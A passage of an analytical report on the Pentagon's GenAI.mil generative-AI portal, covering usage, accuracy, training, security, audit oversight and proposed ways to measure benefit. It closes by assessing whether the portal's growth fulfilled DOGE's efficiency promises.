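Most agents seem to have had little use. In the spring, Michael's office reported on LinkedIn about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 100,000 agents, including any sessions in which creators were testing them. A few popular agents probably account for many of the sessions, which would leave even fewer for the rest. Low use of most agents isn't necessarily a failure, since one good agent for checking travel claims could be more useful than 10,000 abandoned ones.

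Nobody has publicly compared the agents with how staff did the same tasks before. Michael said at the Hudson Institute that his staff "do case studies" of what people use the tool for and share the results across the department. Those studies might include times and error rates, but he described them as a way to find and spread uses.

### Accuracy and training

Constantin noted in June that the Pentagon had published nothing about how often GenAI.mil makes mistakes or how good its answers are. Rogelberg wrote that "the jury is out" on whether the work was any good. The Pentagon did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

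Constantin considered the risk fairly low for office work because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about accuracy, but it weakens the claim that GenAI.mil saved time. Checking drafts also takes time, and neither Michael nor Glassman mentioned counting it.

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* contains some of the most detailed accounts of the quality of the portal's output. They come from service members and officials, most of them anonymous, who spoke to reporters in the portal's second week. An infantry corporal had used it to write entire standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions for a unit's routine tasks. He wrote an outline and told the model exactly what he wanted, and it covered points he hadn't considered. He said he had received a lot of praise for the work, but warned that the models are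 sometimes wrong and that users must check everything.

A reservist who used GenAI.mil for 60-day training plans said the plans were fine but lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic, low-quality text. He still expected the portal to make some of his work more efficient later. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had given its staff, while another official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT.

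Based on these accounts, results likely depended a lot on the task and on how much guidance the user gave the model. The accounts don't establish how common good or bad results were, because reporters spoke to only a few people, and the tool was less than two weeks old at the time.

A defense official said that the portal's version of Gemini drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn this feature off, but the official doubted that most would know to look for the setting. Google told DefenseScoop that the portal used retrieval-augmented generation, but didn't answer detailed questions. Web sources can also make answers more accurate by giving the model up-to-date facts, so "catastrophic" is probably too strong for an ordinary memo.

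Training could have helped with such problems, but users in December said they had received none. The department's first press release had promised "no-cost training", as the advocacy group Special Operations Association of America pointed out in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he wouldn't use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for.

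Michael reasonably presented the 50,000 training sign-ups and the waiting list as a sign of enthusiasm. But the waiting list also means that six months after the launch, staff still had to wait for a course on a tool the defense secretary had told them to use immediately. According to MeriTalk, the Marine Corps' AI lead said in July that workforce training would help determine how much further the portal spread.

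### Security and careless use

The harm from a security breach could far outweigh the time saved on drafting, and a comparison of hours wouldn't include it. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argued that convenience would gradually make staff careless about what they typed or uploaded. He cited research finding that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or questionnaires. He also pointed to military enthusiasts who had posted restricted documents on a video game's forums to win arguments about weapons.

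Cody's article is an opinion piece about what might happen, and he acknowledged that the rollout had not led to a catastrophic breach. Michael told the Hudson audience that there was "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil had guardrails. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the department also has rules for. The comparison understates the difference between the two tools, because people don't normally paste a whole planning document into a search box.

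But the portal may also have reduced the risk of leaks. Some of the troops who spoke to DefenseScoop had previously used public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that they had exposed military data. GenAI.mil is approved for controlled unclassified information. Whether it made leaks more or less likely depends on how many people it moved off public chatbots and how many it encouraged to share documents they otherwise wouldn't have shared.

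### What independent auditors have examined

Neither GAO nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have measured time saved or the quality of work on GenAI.mil, though both published documents about the department's AI in 2026.

GAO's October report on how the department oversees the responsible use of AI recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office address its staffing needs and clarify who does what in the forum where officials discuss these issues. One of the office's divisions is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026.

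For the same report, GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. The projects included automatic target recognition, so the answers are weak evidence about office chatbots. But if some offices are unsure whether anyone will monitor a specific project, it's unlikely that anyone is systematically checking memos written by 1.5 million people.

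The inspector general's work is less directly relevant. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) is a two-page memo from 29 June announcing a review of whether officials had acted on recommendations from five earlier reports, on subjects such as language technology, quantum technology and Maven. In one of the five, a 2024 evaluation of the Chief Digital and AI Office, the inspector general looked only at strategy and policy and left the office's AI products for a possible future evaluation, for which GenAI.mil would be an obvious subject.

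### How the department could measure the benefit

A controlled trial would be the most direct test. The department could take several hundred similar tasks, such as award recommendations or contract summaries, and assign half of them at random to staff using GenAI.mil and half to staff working without it. Random assignment would keep enthusiasts from choosing the tasks that AI does well. Staff would log all their hours, including time spent checking and rewriting, until someone signed the final version. Reviewers who didn't know which documents involved AI would then grade them and count the factual errors.

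Reports to Congress would be easier to study, because the department already prints an estimated cost on each cover. It could compare the costs of the same annual reports before and after December 2025, adjusting for changes in pay. It would also need to record how much time reviewers spent on each report and how often they sent it back. Congressional staff could grade the old and new versions without seeing the dates, which would help show whether Glassman's team did write its best report in five years.

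An audit of errors should separate tasks by how much a mistake matters. An average error rate across all uses would mostly reflect emails, where a wrong word is usually harmless. DefenseScoop's sources were more worried about risk assessments for firing ranges, where an uncaught error could injure someone.

For agents, the department could publish how many people other than the creator had used each one in the past month.

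The department gave everyone access to GenAI.mil on the same day in December, so it can't compare offices that had the portal with offices still waiting for it. It could still make fair comparisons in other ways. It could offer training places by lottery to people on the waiting list and check whether those who got one finished their work faster or made fewer mistakes than those who didn't. It could run the same test with its GenAI.mil Task Force, which sends technical experts into units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to streamline their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). And if it introduces commercial models on its secret networks a few offices at a time, in random order, it could compare the offices that have them with those still waiting.

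## Whether the growth delivered on DOGE's promise of efficiency

No Pentagon official appears to have said that the growth in AI use fulfilled DOGE's promise of efficiency. Fortune made that link in a headline that attributed it to the Pentagon, but the article treated it with doubt. A member of DOGE's Pentagon team did help launch the GenAI.mil portal. But DOGE reported its results as dollars saved, and nobody seems to have publicly traced any budget or staffing cut to GenAI.mil.

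### What DOGE was supposed to do

President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the executive order *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). The order states DOGE's purpose as "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". Trump renamed the US Digital Service, an Obama-era technology office, the US DOGE Service. Within it he set up a temporary organization that had an 18-month agenda and would end on 4 July 2026. He also told every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

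The DOGE executive order includes a "Software Modernization Initiative" to improve the government's software, networks and IT systems. A chatbot portal for office staff would fit that description well, though the order doesn't mention AI and has no savings target.

DOGE soon became better known for cutting spending. Samson, a reporter for the news site NextShark, wrote that it had promised to slash "trillions" from the federal budget. In February 2025 Trump signed another order, which required agencies to work with their DOGE teams to find contracts, grants and property they could give up, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

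Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that Elon Musk's time at DOGE began with "grand claims of AI efficiencies". The article gives one example of DOGE itself using AI, and the aim was to cut grants rather than paperwork. Court documents show that DOGE used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity programs, and that it canceled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and cooling system.

### What it claimed to have saved

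By July 2026, DOGE had listed $215 billion in savings on its Wall of Receipts web page. That is about 11% of $2 trillion, the minimum amount that "trillions" can mean. Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* noted that the public receipts don't fully document the figure.

GAO examined the $110 billion that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases, or about half of the total.

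| Type | Number listed | Savings DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61 billion | DOGE didn't use its own stated method for most of the savings |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49 billion | DOGE gave too little information to check the method for 96% of the savings |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | The listed savings add up to only $53.5 million, and agencies were already ending 108 of the leases before DOGE existed |

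The Defense Department was one of the three agencies where DOGE claimed the largest contract savings. Those claims included $1.7 billion from a Defense Health Agency contract for IT services at more than 700 military treatment facilities, almost 3% of all the contract savings DOGE claimed across the government. DOGE had marked the contract for termination, but the government saved nothing because officials never ended the contract or reduced its scope, value or funding.

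GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed. But it looked closely at only 31 and didn't choose them to be representative, and DOGE didn't answer its questions, so the true savings at the Pentagon could be large or small.

The administration also cut civilian jobs, including in the Pentagon's AI office. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*, reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office had lost senior leaders and technical staff in an "exodus" associated with Trump's workforce reductions. The day before GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael said he was having to "rebuild talent" there. He and his team were contacting and interviewing candidates on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays". The staff cuts extended beyond DOGE, so DOGE may not have caused all of these departures. But the departures made it harder for the department to introduce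 AI, at least for a while.

### How it ended

Musk left DOGE in May 2025. That November, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity", but two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. Kupor also wrote that DOGE had "catalyzed" changes that agencies would now make permanent, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain ‘alive and well’*.

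DOGE's temporary organization formally ended on 4 July 2026. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told a congressional hearing that there were "no plans to do kind of a closing DOGE report", E&E News reported. Without such a report, the administration may never officially list what it counts as DOGE's achievements or say whether they include GenAI.mil.

By then agencies were also replacing some of the staff they had lost. The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026) reported that the hiring freeze had ended and that the government had posted more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,000 in the last five months of 2025. These figures cover the whole government and count postings rather than hires, so they don't show whether the Pentagon's workforce was growing again.

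The dates make it hard to credit DOGE with the growth in AI use. DOGE was busiest in early 2025, and by April it had reported 65% of its contract terminations and 92% of its grant terminations. The Pentagon's AI use was still low that August, when Michael said fewer than 50,000 people were using it at work. GenAI.mil opened in December, seven months after Musk left and a few weeks after Kupor said DOGE no longer existed.

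### How Fortune made the link

The headline on Rogelberg's article of 19 June 2026 begins with "The Pentagon claims" and describes the 1,775% increase as "paying off the DOGE promise a year later". The page also has a separate title, of the kind browsers show in a tab, which reads "Pentagon officials say AI use in the agency has increased by 1,775%" and does not mention DOGE.

The article itself makes a weaker claim. It says that if one of DOGE's goals was "to leverage technology" to reduce time spent on bureaucratic work, Pentagon officials "say they've notched a victory". The condition about DOGE is Rogelberg's. The officials claim that AI saves time, based on examples such as Michael's 200-hour report. Rogelberg quotes no official who mentions DOGE, and the department didn't respond to Fortune.

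A month earlier, Michael had called GenAI.mil "one of our most immediate victories in rapid AI deployment" in his written testimony to the House subcommittee. He was praising the speed of the launch, not a reduction in bureaucracy.

Pentagon officials claim that AI saves time on paperwork. Fortune, not the Pentagon, compared this with one of DOGE's aims, though anyone who read only the headline would reasonably think the Pentagon had invoked DOGE.

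The rest of the article is critical. Rogelberg writes that DOGE's claims about AI led to mass layoffs and "not much evidence of anything else". Rogelberg stresses that only 43% of staff were using AI, questions the quality of their work, and notes that the Pentagon has never passed an audit, asking whether AI is enough to overcome "that kind of internal dysfunction".

In one sentence, Rogelberg suggests that DOGE caused the growth, writing that AI deployment "snowballed following the creation of DOGE". The article's main figure for this is the 70% rise in federal AI projects in 2025, but that count excludes the Pentagon. The Brookings totals imply that the number of projects roughly tripled in 2024, before DOGE existed. Percentage growth slowed after DOGE began, although agencies added more projects in 2025 than in 2024.

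### What officials said about efficiency

Michael didn't mention DOGE in the Hudson Institute transcript, even when explaining why he joined the government. He said he was drawn by Trump and Pete Hegseth, whom he called "two disruptors".

He did say that the department was using AI for tasks that require "human drudgery" so that people would have more time for "the most important consequential things". This overlaps with DOGE's stated goal of productivity, but not with how DOGE measured success. If an analyst saves an hour on a form and spends it studying satellite images, the department may well be better off, but its budget stays the same.

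Michael didn't promise a smaller budget, either. At the same event, he defended Trump's request for $1.5 trillion in defense spending, part of which would go to "AI arsenal", a plan to build more computing capacity for the department. He argued that the military needed a "one-time chunk of reinvigoration dollars" to repair neglected programs and build new weapons. An official can want both a larger military and less paperwork, but this talk gave listeners little reason to think of DOGE.

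In his May testimony, Michael wrote that the department's AI strategy would "drive massive efficiencies" in its business operations. In his account of GenAI.mil, he credits the next step, putting AI on classified networks, to Trump's directive to expand AI across the government. The account doesn't mention DOGE or give any savings in dollars.

One example in the testimony comes closer to a claim about staffing. A full operations order for an Army corps can run to more than 2,000 pages, and writing one had historically taken a team of technical writers six to nine months. Michael wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce one for an exercise in six weeks, with nine writers.

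If the comparison is fair, the corps finished in a quarter of the time or less. But Michael didn't give the size of the usual team, so there is no way to calculate how much labor the corps saved. He also didn't say how good the order was or whether anyone's job had become unnecessary. He presented the example as evidence of faster planning and readiness.

Other officials spoke of efficiency in general terms. In the Department of War's launch announcement, Hegseth said AI tools offered "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency". The day before, Michael had described one category of AI use as making "the worker more efficient and more productive", something any large organization would want to do, Vincent reported. The word "efficiency" alone doesn't establish a link to DOGE, because businesses and governments used it long before DOGE existed.

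### Who created GenAI.mil

The launch announcement credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in Michael's office and doesn't mention DOGE. It presents the portal as a way to carry out the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and Trump's "mandate" that month for AI superiority.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, may have played an indirect part. Rogelberg reported that Google and other technology companies agreed with the GSA in 2025 to offer federal agencies their AI tools at a discount. GenAI.mil opened with a Google product, Gemini for Government, but the announcement doesn't give a price or mention the GSA. If the Pentagon got the discount, it saved money on the purchase regardless of how many people used the portal or what they did with it.

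The best evidence that DOGE was involved is that the Pentagon made Gavin Kliger, a former member of its DOGE team, its chief data officer in March 2026. The job put him "at the center of the Department’s most ambitious AI efforts", according to the announcement quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* (2026). Kliger is a software engineer who had spent about five years at the data company Databricks before joining the government in 2025.

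The Pentagon credited Kliger with a critical role in helping to launch GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026). Other outlets described his role differently. MeriTalk reported that he "oversaw" the launch, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s new chief data officer to push ‘AI capabilities to warfighters’* (2026) said he "helped oversee" it, and Edwards's *Gavin Kliger Named Pentagon Chief Data Officer* (2026) said only that he "helped launch" it. All four reports appeared within days of the Pentagon's announcement and seem to rely on it, so they probably count as one piece of evidence.

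It is still good evidence because the Pentagon itself volunteered the connection. An engineer on an agency's DOGE team who worked on new software for staff was also doing what Trump's original order described. Others from the team may have worked on the portal besides Kliger, but it's hard for outsiders to identify them because DOGE never published a list of its members (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

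But Kliger's involvement doesn't make GenAI.mil a DOGE project. The same Pentagon announcement credited him with work on Drone Dominance, a program to buy large numbers of attack drones, not to cut costs. Michael said the department had set aside $1 billion for it. Members of the DOGE team evidently worked on whatever Hegseth prioritized. Kliger's official biography, the War Department's *Gavin Kliger*, mentions neither DOGE nor GenAI.mil, though it is short and may focus on his current job.

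Musk is separately connected to the portal through xAI, the company behind Grok. Air University reported that in January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would be added to GenAI.mil and thanked Musk and his "incredible team". Musk had left DOGE by then, and Hegseth was thanking him as a supplier.

### Whether GenAI.mil counts as a DOGE success

There is a reasonable case for Fortune's framing if DOGE's promise was the one in the executive order. Trump asked for modern software that would make the government more productive, and within a year the Pentagon, with help from a member of its DOGE team, had given three million people an approved chatbot. Staff use it for the kind of paperwork people complain about in bureaucracies, and at least some say it helps.

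AI could also have helped the department cope with the job cuts. Jacob Glassman said his team had lost people but used GenAI.mil to finish the report to Congress. If that happened often, the portal may have made the cuts less damaging. But it can't have been the reason for the cuts made before December 2025, and neither Glassman nor Michael has said how many short-staffed offices used it this way.

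The case that the growth didn't deliver on DOGE's promise is stronger, because DOGE also promised to save money and the growth figures don't measure savings. A login uses a little computing time and saves no money by itself. Saving staff time reduces spending only if the department then employs fewer people, pays contractors for fewer hours, or stops buying something.

The savings would also be modest compared with DOGE's claims. Half a million regular users saving ten minutes a day would save 9,200 full-time years of work. Assuming that a full-time year costs $150,000 in pay and benefits, that time would be worth about $1.4 billion, or less than 1% of the $215 billion that DOGE claims on its website. The department would also have to subtract its spending on the portal, which it doesn't appear to have published.

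GAO's findings about DOGE are a reason to be careful with any such estimate. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a single contract that was never canceled, and GAO could discover this because contracts are documented. The hours that staff say they saved are much less well documented, so a mistaken claim about GenAI.mil would be harder to catch.

Some savings from the portal would be easier to verify. Fox Business reported that DOGE's claimed savings included money from canceling duplicate software licenses. GenAI.mil may have produced a similar saving by replacing NIPRGPT, which the Air Force presumably no longer pays to run. That saving could be checked if the Air Force published NIPRGPT's annual cost and the department published how much of GenAI.mil's bill comes from former NIPRGPT users.
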